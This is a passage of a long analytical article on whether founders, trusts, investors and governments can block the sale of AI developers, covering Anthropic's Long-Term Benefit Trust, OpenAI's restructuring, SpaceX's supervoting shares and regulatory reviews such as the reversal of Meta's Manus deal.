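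On top of the 50.1%, the founders have votes from their own Class A shares, which they can cast as they like. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei and similar numbers for the other six founders, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. These figures include some stock options and shares that Amodei votes on behalf of others.

### How many directors does the trust choose?

Shortly before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and company president Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats. It had filled three of them with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

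The prospectus says that Class T directors will hold a majority of the authorized seats, which means at least four on a board of seven. Its cover says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect them. The qualification matters because the trust reportedly needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint the seventh director, whose seat Mowshowitz calls "trickier" than the trust's others.

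This would explain why press accounts disagree about how many seats the trust has. It has four if the seventh director counts as its own, and three if only directors it can choose freely count. The trust needs the fourth seat to control the board. Daniela Amodei, a member of Founder LLC, has a say over that seat because she sits on the nominating committee, as Reuters noted in a report carried by KSL. A listed company would ordinarily need an independent committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules.

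An empty seat can also deprive the trust of its majority. Under the September certificate, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With three directors on each side and the seventh seat vacant, Dario Amodei would have decided the result. If that rule survived the listing, the trust needs to keep the seventh seat filled, but it has been slow to fill seats. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce Kreps's election until May 2024. His seat was still vacant five months after he left.

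### Does Class T stock carry a veto?

The prospectus gives Class T stock no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and mergers and sales of substantially all the assets are such matters. Anthropic's description of the stock on the prospectus's cover adds no separate right to refuse them. The 2023 accounts and the readings of the earlier certificates also mention notice but not consent.

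If the board proposed an amendment cancelling the trust's power to elect directors, however, the trust could probably block it through Delaware's default class vote, since it holds the only Class T share. It would have no class vote on most other amendments, including a rewrite of Anthropic's mission. A class vote also doesn't help if the share's original terms already allow somebody else to end its powers, as the investors in Mary's Gone Crackers found.

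Advance notice can give the trust a chance to change the board before a deal goes through. Under the certificate that Stein-Perlman read, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days' notice before it sold or transferred stock with at least half the voting power. He would have preferred a 2% threshold. The September 2026 version also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, which could alert the trust to some licences as well as sales. Still, five days is not long for five trustees to assess a transaction, find new directors and appoint them.

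### A hostile bid

Suppose a chip maker called Kestrel offers $2 trillion for Anthropic, which expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Assume the founders own a tenth of the Class A stock, and that they and the trust oppose the bid.

1. **Kestrel proposes a merger.** At least four of the seven directors must approve. The trust's three directors and the three whom stockholders elect all refuse, so the seventh director makes no difference.
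2. **Kestrel offers to buy Class A shares directly.** Neither the trust nor Founder LLC can stop other people from selling. If every holder except the founders accepts, Kestrel has 90% of the Class A votes, or 44.9% of the total. The founders have 55.1%, made up of the 50.1% from Class F and 5% from their own shares.
3. **Kestrel buys out Amazon and Google.** Their Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. But the weight of the Class F share adjusts, so the founders still have 50.1% before counting their own stock.
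4. **Kestrel tries to take over the board.** It loses the election for all three of the stockholders' seats, and it has no vote on the Class T directors.

Kestrel's best chance is a split among the founders. Suppose three support its candidates, three oppose them and one abstains. No option has four votes, so the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, of which Kestrel has 90%. If the Class F votes divide in the same proportion, Kestrel has 90% of the whole vote and wins all three seats.

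A merger still needs the approval of one more director. The trust can keep its three directors in place, but the seventh director now has the deciding vote. If that seat is empty, the board splits three to three, and the chief executive can break the tie only if he is also a director. Kestrel has just replaced Amodei on the board, so the tie would stand, the merger would fail, and the trust would be the last obstacle to the bid.

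UA.News reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could also hinder attempts to remove directors. A hostile bidder would face a bigger obstacle than that, because either a united group of founders or a trust with enough loyal directors could defeat the bid alone.

### A merger the board supports

A friendly merger tests the trust much more severely, and Anthropic's board might want one if revenue disappointed. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has $131 billion in cash and short-term investments but has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The board might see merging with a rich chip maker as a way to pay for it.

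Suppose the board is ready to approve a merger with Kestrel by five votes to two. The three stockholder-elected directors support it, as do the seventh director and one of the three whom the trust chose freely. Most of the founders also favour it, but the trustees think Kestrel would take too many risks with powerful models.

The trust can replace its own director who supports the merger with one who opposes it, but the deal would still pass four to three. If the trust can also remove the seventh director, and the nominating committee accepts a replacement who opposes the merger, the board would vote four to three against and the deal would never go to a stockholder vote.

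If the committee refuses the replacement, the vote is three to three. Amodei could break the tie in favour of the merger if the rule from September still applies and he has no conflict of interest. The trustees could argue that he has one, for example because Kestrel has offered him a senior job, but they might need a court to agree.

After the board approves the merger, the stockholders vote on it, and the trust has no vote. Founder LLC's 50.1% is enough to pass it even if every public investor votes no. Four founders can normally decide how those shares are voted, although a sale could require a larger majority of the founders. The trust could still change the board before the deal closes, but the company would already have signed the contract and might have to pay heavily to get out of it.

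The merger could also eliminate the Class T share. Under the *Warner* ruling, the trust's class vote on amendments would not prevent this unless the certificate expressly extended that vote to mergers. The trust could expect little money for the share because it has no economic rights.

The merger would fail, however, if the founders opposed it, because Delaware requires a majority of the outstanding votes and all the other voting stock together has only 49.9%. Founder LLC therefore has the strongest veto over a sale of Anthropic, although the certificate doesn't call it a veto. It isn't an outside veto, because the founders include the chief executive and the president.

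| Step | What can the trust do? | What can Founder LLC do? | What can other Class A holders do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board vote on a merger | Stop it with four opposing directors | Influence it through the three directors whom stockholders elect | Very little |
| Stockholder vote on a merger | Nothing | Pass or defeat it alone | Defeat nothing that the founders support |
| Direct offer for Class A shares | Nothing, but it keeps its power over Class T directors | Outvote the buyer afterwards | Refuse to sell their own shares |
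| Sale of substantially all the assets | Stop it with four opposing directors | Pass or defeat it alone in the stockholder vote | Defeat nothing that the founders support |
| Licence of a model | Act through its directors, probably with advance notice | Influence it through the directors whom stockholders elect | Very little |

### Who can end the trust's powers now?

The old override counted votes by preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they go public. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and the employees, who vote through their Class E stock, can now overrule the trust together. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity.

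The change moves the override from investors to insiders. Morley and colleagues had defended the original version as a way to protect stockholders from the trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading, public investors cannot use the new version. In June 2026, before the founders' share became public, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported criticism from Harvard Law that investors could override the trust. The new structure largely answers that criticism, but it lets managers end their supervision by the trust's directors if enough employees agree.

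The employees are a real check, since the founders cannot vote the Class E stock for them. It is less certain that they are independent, because they work for the founders and most would gain from a higher share price. Linking their votes to charitable pledges only partly removes that incentive, since a higher price also means more money for their chosen charities.

If the override requires an ordinary amendment to the certificate, it must start with a board resolution, which the trust's directors could refuse to propose if they had a majority. They could not block it this way if a provision ended the trust's powers as soon as the founders and employees had voted.

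If the Class T stock disappeared while Founder LLC still had its votes, the founders would presumably elect the whole board. KSL's report says directors would remain bound by the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This safeguard is modest, because the directors would still have to consider the mission but would no longer be chosen by people who cared about it.

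The Class F share has its own expiry rules. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The trust would become more powerful after that. Its Class T stock would survive, while the Class E stock would expire with Class F, so the founders and employees could no longer overrule the trust. Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the remaining directors. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so a bidder who bought most of the Class A stock might need several annual meetings to win all the seats open to it. But the founders would lose their power to block a friendly merger. Class A holders could approve one by a simple majority, and the trust would have to stop it through the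 board.

### If the trustees and founders disagree

The founders can decide any general stockholder vote, and the trust can decide a board vote if it has four directors who agree with it. A merger needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so it fails if the founders and the trust disagree. This division of power protects Anthropic from a sale better than either the founders or the trust could alone.

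The same division could cause trouble if the trustees lost confidence in Amodei. NDTV Profit explains that the trust cannot dismiss him directly and must act through the board. It would again need the seventh director's vote, or a replacement acceptable to the nominating committee. The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust.

Dismissing Amodei would not give the trust control of the Class F share either. Even if founders lost their votes in Founder LLC when they left the company, the board would have to push out five of the seven and then wait about a year and a half. The founders and employees could probably override the trust long before then. Knowing this, the trustees might avoid a confrontation even when they had the votes to dismiss Amodei.

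The trust may also have made promises that limit its choice of directors. In the September certificate, loops found signs that the trust had signed a separate voting agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and thought this agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If the trust had promised to keep particular people on the board, it could not safely replace them to stop a merger.

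### Is the override a safeguard or a loophole?

Anthropic defends the override by arguing that nobody had tried this structure before. It calls the trust an experiment and says that people rarely get such things right on the first try. It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to bypass it without making mistakes permanent. It raised the thresholds for an override over time because it expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew.

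This argument is stronger because the trustees choose their own successors. No stockholder can vote them out, and the trust has no beneficiaries to complain. One-year terms help only if the other trustees are willing to replace a colleague. Without an override, careless trustees, or a small group that had captured the trust, could keep choosing most of Anthropic's board indefinitely.

Critics do not necessarily object to every override. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that outsiders could not judge this one without knowing the thresholds, who controlled the votes and what the trust agreement said. He found no major problem in the certificate and counted that as a small point in Anthropic's favour. loops asked the company to publish the trust and voting agreements, arguing that its stated purpose is to benefit humanity and that the public should know who governs its models.

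A more basic objection is that people are most likely to agree to remove the trust when it blocks something they want, and an offer worth $500 billion more than the company's market value would give founders and employees a strong shared reason to do so. The override would then be available in the situation the trust exists for. Anthropic's case for the override is much stronger for slow problems, such as a poor method of choosing trustees. A long delay before any override took effect would still let the company fix those problems, and would make the override far less useful to anyone trying to complete a sale.

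## What can investors and other shareholders block?

Anthropic's earlier override depended partly on investors who held preferred stock. In a private company, such investors usually have vetoes, which they negotiate to protect their money. A veto may therefore help or harm the company's mission, depending on which outcome pays them better.

### Preferred stockholders' consent rights

Preferred stockholders typically have a liquidation preference, which means that in a sale or liquidation they get back at least what they paid before common stockholders receive anything. They can convert their shares into common stock instead if that would pay more.

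These investors often hold a minority of the votes, so they ask for a list of decisions that require approval from a majority of the preferred stock. The list usually covers selling the company, issuing new shares that rank level with or ahead of theirs, and changing the terms of their shares. Some lists, such as the one MPower's lenders negotiated, go much further.

Delaware's default class vote gives investors only some of this protection. If a company proposes to amend its certificate of incorporation to halve the liquidation preference, the preferred stock votes separately and can block the amendment. The default vote doesn't cover a sale of the company, and a company can use a merger to avoid it, as Warner's preferred stockholder found. It also doesn't stop a company from creating shares that rank ahead of existing ones. Delaware courts have long reasoned that a new senior class leaves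 the terms of the older shares unchanged, even though those shares now rank lower. Investors who want a veto over senior shares have to write one into the certificate.

Suppose investors paid $2 billion for all the preferred stock of Plover, an invented AI developer. In a sale, they can take their $2 billion back or convert into 20% of the common stock. Converting pays more only if the sale price exceeds $10 billion. At any price between $2 billion and $10 billion, the investors receive $2 billion, so they have little reason to accept an offer in that range unless they think Plover is about to fail.

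| Offer for Plover | Investors receive | Everyone else receives | Investors' likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion from a careful developer | $2 billion | $1 billion | Refuse and wait for a higher price |
| $15 billion from a reckless developer | $3 billion | $12 billion | Consent |

If the reckless developer had made the $3 billion offer, the investors' refusal would have protected the mission, but only by accident.

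The investors might also stop Plover's founders from creating a mission veto, such as a golden share that lets a foundation block a sale. The golden share would carry no economic rights, so an investor veto limited to new senior shares probably wouldn't apply. An investor veto over any amendment to the certificate would apply, and the investors would have a good reason to use it, since the foundation could later turn down the $15 billion. A mission veto is easier to create before investors have this power. Anthropic wrote the forerunner of its trust into the documents for its 2021 funding round, when new investors could still decide whether to accept it.

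Safety decisions are rarely on the list of actions that investors can veto. Plover could skip a safety test or delay a product without their consent. But if a long delay left it short of cash and it needed to sell senior shares, the investors could block the sale, or agree only if Plover released the product sooner.

### Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI's restructuring

Microsoft had more to bargain with than its shares when OpenAI wanted to restructure. According to Fortune, the companies' 2019 partnership, which gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for expensive computing power, also limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Neither Fortune nor the companies' own announcement describes a formal veto over the recapitalization. But OpenAI was restructuring to raise money more easily, and a new structure would have been much less useful if the old limit had remained.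 OpenAI also had to meet its investors' deadline, which *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) puts in late 2026. The restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft supported OpenAI's recapitalization and that they had signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property no longer covered consumer hardware.

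The terms on AGI mattered most for OpenAI's mission. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models had previously excluded those developed after AGI. The new agreement extended these rights through 2032 and included post-AGI models, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI also accepted that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Since AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, the panel protected Microsoft against a premature or self-serving declaration. But because of the panel, OpenAI could no longer end that exclusivity on its own judgement, even for good safety reasons.

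The companies loosened these terms six months later, as Microsoft (2026) announced:

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | API products, which let developers build on its models, mostly on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally appear first on Azure |
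| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology's progress, up to a total cap |

Under the amendment, OpenAI would no longer save money on these payments by declaring AGI.

If every share has one vote, Microsoft's 27% stake is well short of the half needed to block a merger of OpenAI Group. Its licence to use OpenAI's models could still discourage a bidder. Anyone who bought OpenAI Group before 2032 would presumably have to honour it, and a competitor of Microsoft would pay less for technology that Microsoft could also use.

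### The February 2025 bid for OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating its new structure, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion in cash for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled it. The nonprofit's board unanimously refused on February 14, 2025, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

The board based its refusal on the mission rather than the price. A lawyer for OpenAI wrote to Musk's side that the proposal "is not in the best interests of OAI's mission and is rejected", according to Spectrum News 13 (2025). Another lawyer for the board said that serving the mission was the directors' "sole fiduciary duty". Directors of an ordinary company may also refuse to sell, but they must justify the refusal to stockholders who might want the money. The nonprofit had no stockholders, so nobody could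 vote its directors out for rejecting the $97.4 billion bid.

It is not clear how much Musk wanted the deal. He was already suing to stop OpenAI's conversion, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. Altman called the offer a competitor's attempt to "slow us down". OpenAI argued in court that the bid contradicted Musk's lawsuit, in which he claimed that nobody could transfer the nonprofit's assets for private gain.

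Even a refused bid can affect a restructuring, because it suggests a price for the charity's assets. Nolan mentions a planned payment of around half Musk's bid, which is more than the $30 billion in other reports. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing but couldn't ignore what the bid implied about the assets' value.

The nonprofit's eventual $130 billion stake was worth more than Musk's offer, but OpenAI had also become more valuable. At the time of the bid, OpenAI was discussing new funding at a valuation of up to $300 billion. Musk's offer was about 32% of that figure, while the nonprofit received a 26% stake in October. This difference doesn't prove that the nonprofit got a bad deal, because Musk was bidding for control as well as a financial interest, and the nonprofit kept control through its Class N stock.

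The bid also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's plan at the time, which would have made the nonprofit an ordinary minority stockholder. A bidder could then have ignored it and bought shares from everyone else. The special voting rights in the Financial Times' February report would have let the nonprofit's board overrule other investors, and might also have helped OpenAI answer critics who thought it was abandoning its mission, as Nolan explains. OpenAI's leaders were considering several options, and the report did not say which decisions the rights would cover. The Foundation's consent rights now serve much the same purpose.

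### How a company drops its public benefit status

Stockholders can also remove a company's mission without selling the company. Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed approval from two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become an ordinary corporation, and an ordinary corporation needed the same majority to become a PBC, under the Delaware Code's *§ 363 Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019).

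The Delaware General Assembly changed both rules in *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), which the governor signed on July 16, 2020. A simple majority now suffices in either direction (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this means a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote.

Suppose stockholders who care about a PBC's mission hold 40 million of its 100 million votes. Under the old rule, they could block an amendment ending its PBC status, because the amendment needed two-thirds of the votes. Today the other 60 million votes are enough to pass it. The board still has to propose the amendment, so directors who support the mission can refuse to do so, but the same majority can usually replace them.

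A company can write the two-thirds rule back into its certificate of incorporation. The rule should cover mergers and conversions as well as amendments, because The Trade Desk avoided its own supermajority rule by converting into a Nevada corporation. OpenAI Group instead requires the Foundation to approve any amendment to its mission article. Anthropic's founders could win the stockholder vote with their Class F stock alone, but the board would have to propose the change first.

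The lower threshold also has an advantage for missions, because more companies may be willing to become PBCs if they know they can change their minds. The pressure to give up PBC status often comes from fundraising. In May 2025 Altman conceded that OpenAI might find fundraising easier as a "fully normal company", but said its mission was the reason it did not want to become one (Fortune, 2025).

Musk's own AI developer, xAI, did give up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC and state records. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly straying from its founding principles. He had set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. The company promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and state law required it to have an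 outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder.

Few people seem to have noticed the change. A year later, Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs. The change was in Nevada's public records, but anyone who relied on xAI's original promise would have had to check them to find out about it.

Delaware's new majority rule did not apply, because xAI was a Nevada company. A supermajority rule might not have preserved its status either, since such a rule does little when one person holds most of the votes. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the acquisition as a deal between businesses under common control.

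### What founders' extra votes do to shareholders' vetoes

A stock market listing normally ends preferred stockholders' vetoes, because their shares convert into common stock. Public investors then rely mostly on their ordinary votes. Founders can make those votes almost useless by keeping supervoting shares, which carry several votes each.

Supervoting shares commonly carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and only the founder's shares are supervoting, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so a tenth of the company is enough to decide any ordinary stockholder vote. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Muse models, uses the same ratio. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has a majority of the votes with less than a fifth of the shares. He can defeat any merger, and other stockholders can't block one that he and the board support unless they have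 a separate class vote.

SpaceX gave Musk even more control when it listed in June 2026. It offered the public 555.6 million Class A shares at $135 each, valuing the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation*. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. SpaceX estimated in its *S-1/A#2* that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering.

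SpaceX's Class B holders also separately elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a nine-member board. They keep this right as long as one Class B share exists, so whoever holds most of the Class B stock controls the board, however few votes that stock carries overall. SpaceX's chief executive holds most of it. Anthropic's Class T stock also elects a majority of the board, but an outside trust holds that stock.

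Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chair. A group of fund overseers wrote to the company that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose those jobs only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026).

SpaceX also removed most of its other shareholders' class votes. Texas law, under which SpaceX is incorporated, ordinarily gives a class its own vote on several changes, such as the cancellation of its shares or the creation of a class that ranks ahead of it. SpaceX says in its prospectus that its certificate of formation, the Texas equivalent of a certificate of incorporation, removes these votes for every class except Class B, apart from any rights it grants to other classes later. Delaware's default class vote is harder to remove because it covers even nonvoting shares.

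A hostile bidder could not get around Musk by buying Class A shares, because together they carry less than a fifth of the votes. It also could not easily collect Class B shares from other holders, because these generally convert to Class A shares when sold. Musk can therefore veto any sale of SpaceX, and xAI with it, but this is not an outside veto. He can choose the board, and if the board agrees to a sale, nobody outside management can stop him from approving it.

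SpaceX warns investors that if Musk sold enough shares to lose his majority of the Class B stock, another holder or group could gain the power to choose most of the directors. The company might then change direction without public shareholders having any say.

### The dispute over multi-class shares

Many large investors want companies to give every share one vote. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, has held this view since its founding in 1985. In a 2026 letter to Musk and SpaceX's board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, the Council argues that people who provide a company's money should have votes in proportion to their stake, because otherwise they can't hold its leaders accountable, and the gap can widen as the public's economic stake grows. It also believes unequal votes tend to entrench managers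 and reduce shareholder value over the longer term.

It objected to SpaceX's structure partly because shareholders would have few alternatives to voting. Under SpaceX's proposed bylaws, they would need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering valuation, to sue on the company's behalf. They would also need to hold 3% of the voting shares for six months before submitting a shareholder proposal.

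In its *Investor Brief* (2026), the advocacy group Open MIC says that AI is too consequential for a few "founder kings" to govern without accountability. It blames founder control at social media companies for real-world harms and poor financial results. It urges investors to demand better terms before AI developers go public, while investors have the most leverage.

The claim about poor returns is hard to apply to Meta, which has become one of the world's most valuable companies under Zuckerberg's control. The argument about harm assumes that investors would restrain a founder, which they sometimes would, especially if they feared lawsuits or regulation. But investors can also press a company to put profits first, as Etsy's did, and an AI developer's shareholders might object to a costly delay in releasing a model.

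Founders argue that extra votes let them pursue projects that ordinary shareholders might abandon. SpaceX expects to spend heavily for years on AI computing in orbit and settlements on other worlds, and concedes that these projects may never make a profit. It also tells investors that it depends heavily on Musk and that losing him could damage its mission-driven culture. A founder with secure control can turn down a high bid or hold back an unsafe product without fear that investors will dismiss him. The Council of Institutional Investors itself accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value, and doesn't doubt SpaceX's ability to attract capital. Investors who dislike the terms can also decline to buy the shares, although funds that track a stock index have less choice.

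This is a good argument for letting founders plan far ahead, but a weaker one for trusting them to protect a company's mission, because their votes protect it only while they support it. xAI dropped its public benefit status under Musk's leadership.

As a compromise, the Council wants supervoting shares to revert to one vote each within seven years of a listing, unless every class of shareholders votes to keep them. SpaceX's filing set no such limit. A seven-year limit would give founders time to establish their plans before they had to answer to other shareholders. If a developer relied on its founders to refuse a sale, bidders would also know when the founders' extra votes were due to end and could bid again then.

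## When can governments block the sale of an AI developer?

A government may be able to stop the sale of an AI developer even if the developer's founders, directors and stockholders all support it. It can use merger control, which protects competition, or foreign investment review, which protects national security. Both powers come from statute, so a company can't avoid them by changing its certificate of incorporation.

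| Power | Main trigger | Time limit | Legal test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | A purchase worth more than roughly $130 million, with exceptions | 30 days, longer if the agency asks for more documents | May the deal substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly? | The Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission sues, and a judge decides |
| EU merger control | Usually €5 billion in combined worldwide revenue, and €250 million in the EU for each of two companies | 25 working days, then 90 for an in-depth review, both extendable | Would it significantly impede effective competition? | The European Commission |
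| UK merger control | The target has over £100 million in UK revenue, or the companies pass a test based on market share | 40 working days, then 24 weeks, extendable | Would it substantially lessen competition? | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |
| US foreign investment review | A foreign buyer gains control, or certain smaller stakes in a sensitive business | 45 days, then usually up to 45 more, then 15 for the president | Does it threaten to impair national security? | The committee CFIUS can set conditions, but only the president can prohibit a deal |
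| UK National Security and Investment Act | A buyer passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company in a listed sector, such as AI | 30 working days, then 30 more, extendable | Does it create a risk to national security? | A government minister |
| China's foreign investment security review | A foreign buyer gains control of a company in a sensitive field | 15 working days, then 30, then 60 in serious cases, extendable | Does it affect national security? | An office led by the state planner and the commerce ministry |
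| China's technology export licensing | A transfer abroad of technology on a restricted list | 30 working days for the first decision | Would the export harm security or other national interests? | The commerce authorities |

### Competition reviews

An American agency that wants to stop a merger normally has to persuade a federal judge. The European Commission can prohibit one by its own decision, so the companies have to go to court to overturn the decision. In Britain, companies don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, but it can investigate one that has already closed and order the buyer to sell what it bought.

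A young AI company with valuable technology but few customers can fall below the revenue thresholds for merger review. Chip maker Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai fell below the EU threshold, but the European Commission reviewed it at the request of Italy's competition authority, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). The Commission cleared the purchase that December. Three months earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled that a country can refer a deal in this way only if its own law allows it to review the deal. Whether the Commission can examine the purchase of a small developer may therefore depend on member states' own laws.

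### National security reviews

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The president has wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat, and the statute bars courts from reviewing that decision. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law Review, explains that companies can still bring constitutional claims. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that companies must be able to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against them. But the president can still reach the same decision after hearing the rebuttal.

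The purchase of U.S. Steel by Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, shows how much the outcome depends on who is president. The committee agreed that the deal threatened national security but disagreed about what to do. President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions five months later.

CFIUS has no power over a sale to an American buyer, whereas the UK's National Security and Investment Act covers buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A purchase that requires approval under the Act is void if the buyer closes it without approval. Ministers can also examine purchases of assets, including software and know-how. In 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If a developer licensed its model weights instead of selling itself, ministers might therefore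 still be able to block the deal.

### China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Chinese authorities went further in 2026 and reversed Meta's completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect created Manus, then moved its headquarters to Singapore after a funding round led by an American investor. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

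China began investigating Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. In March it barred two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Liu (2026), *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the acquisition. That wording suggests the commission relied on the security review of foreign investment. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator had also reviewed the deal.

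International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says that China could control the sale of Manus, a Singapore company, because Chinese law treats technology developed in China as a domestic asset wherever its owner is registered. That is broader than the export licensing rules, which restrict only listed technologies. Accounts differ on how much of Manus had left China. The Decoder says its core team had moved to Singapore, while International Business Times UK cites a report that its developers were still in Beijing and Wuhan.

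Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", and it had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to undo. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On August 11 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

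The travel ban may have mattered as much as the order's legal basis, because a government that can detain a company's founders has leverage over a sale even if its legal claim is doubtful. The order also came weeks before a summit between Xi and Trump, and observers saw it partly as a bargaining chip. Beijing wanted to keep the technology out of American control, and none of the reported objections concerned the safety of Manus's agent or what Meta might do with it.

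### How a sale can pass every test and still end a safety commitment

Suppose an American investment company with no other AI business buys Anthropic, abolishes the Long-Term Benefit Trust and withdraws the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. The number of competing developers stays the same, so an antitrust agency would struggle to show harm to competition. CFIUS has no jurisdiction because the buyer is American. A British minister could call in the deal for review if Anthropic's UK activities were substantial enough, but would have to identify a risk to national security.

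Competition authorities can consider safety indirectly, as part of the quality they assess alongside price. In its 2016 review of Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, for example, the European Commission treated privacy as something professional networks compete on. If two developers competed for customers on safety, a merger between them might reduce that competition. But this reasoning applies only when a deal reduces competition between developers, and the deal in the example above does not.

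National security is a more promising basis because governments define it broadly. A president could require a foreign buyer to keep testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but would not have to, and a successor could drop the condition. A government might also prefer a buyer with fewer scruples about military work.

British ministers can intervene in mergers on a short list of public interest grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, and can extend the list with Parliament's approval. They did so during the 2008 banking crisis and the pandemic. They could in principle add AI safety, although the merger would still need a sufficient connection to Britain. AI safety statutes are a separate protection because they regulate a developer whoever owns it.

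### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform with more than three million AI models that anyone can download. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that run these models, and the deal would give it ownership of a platform that its competitors depend on.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a blog post that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models from every developer and would work with other companies' chips and cloud services. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports social media users' objection that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

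The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report carried by NDTV. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under Biden and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Indian Express also expects scrutiny in Europe. If Hugging Face earns too little there to meet the EU's threshold for merger review, the European Commission would need a referral from a member state to review the deal, as it did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai.

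At present, probably nobody outside the two companies can make Nvidia keep the promise. A blog post is not normally a contract with its readers. Hugging Face's owners could have written the promise into the sale agreement, but no such term is known, and they will have little reason to enforce one after they have been paid. Users might claim that the statement misled them, but they would have to show that they had standing and had suffered a loss.

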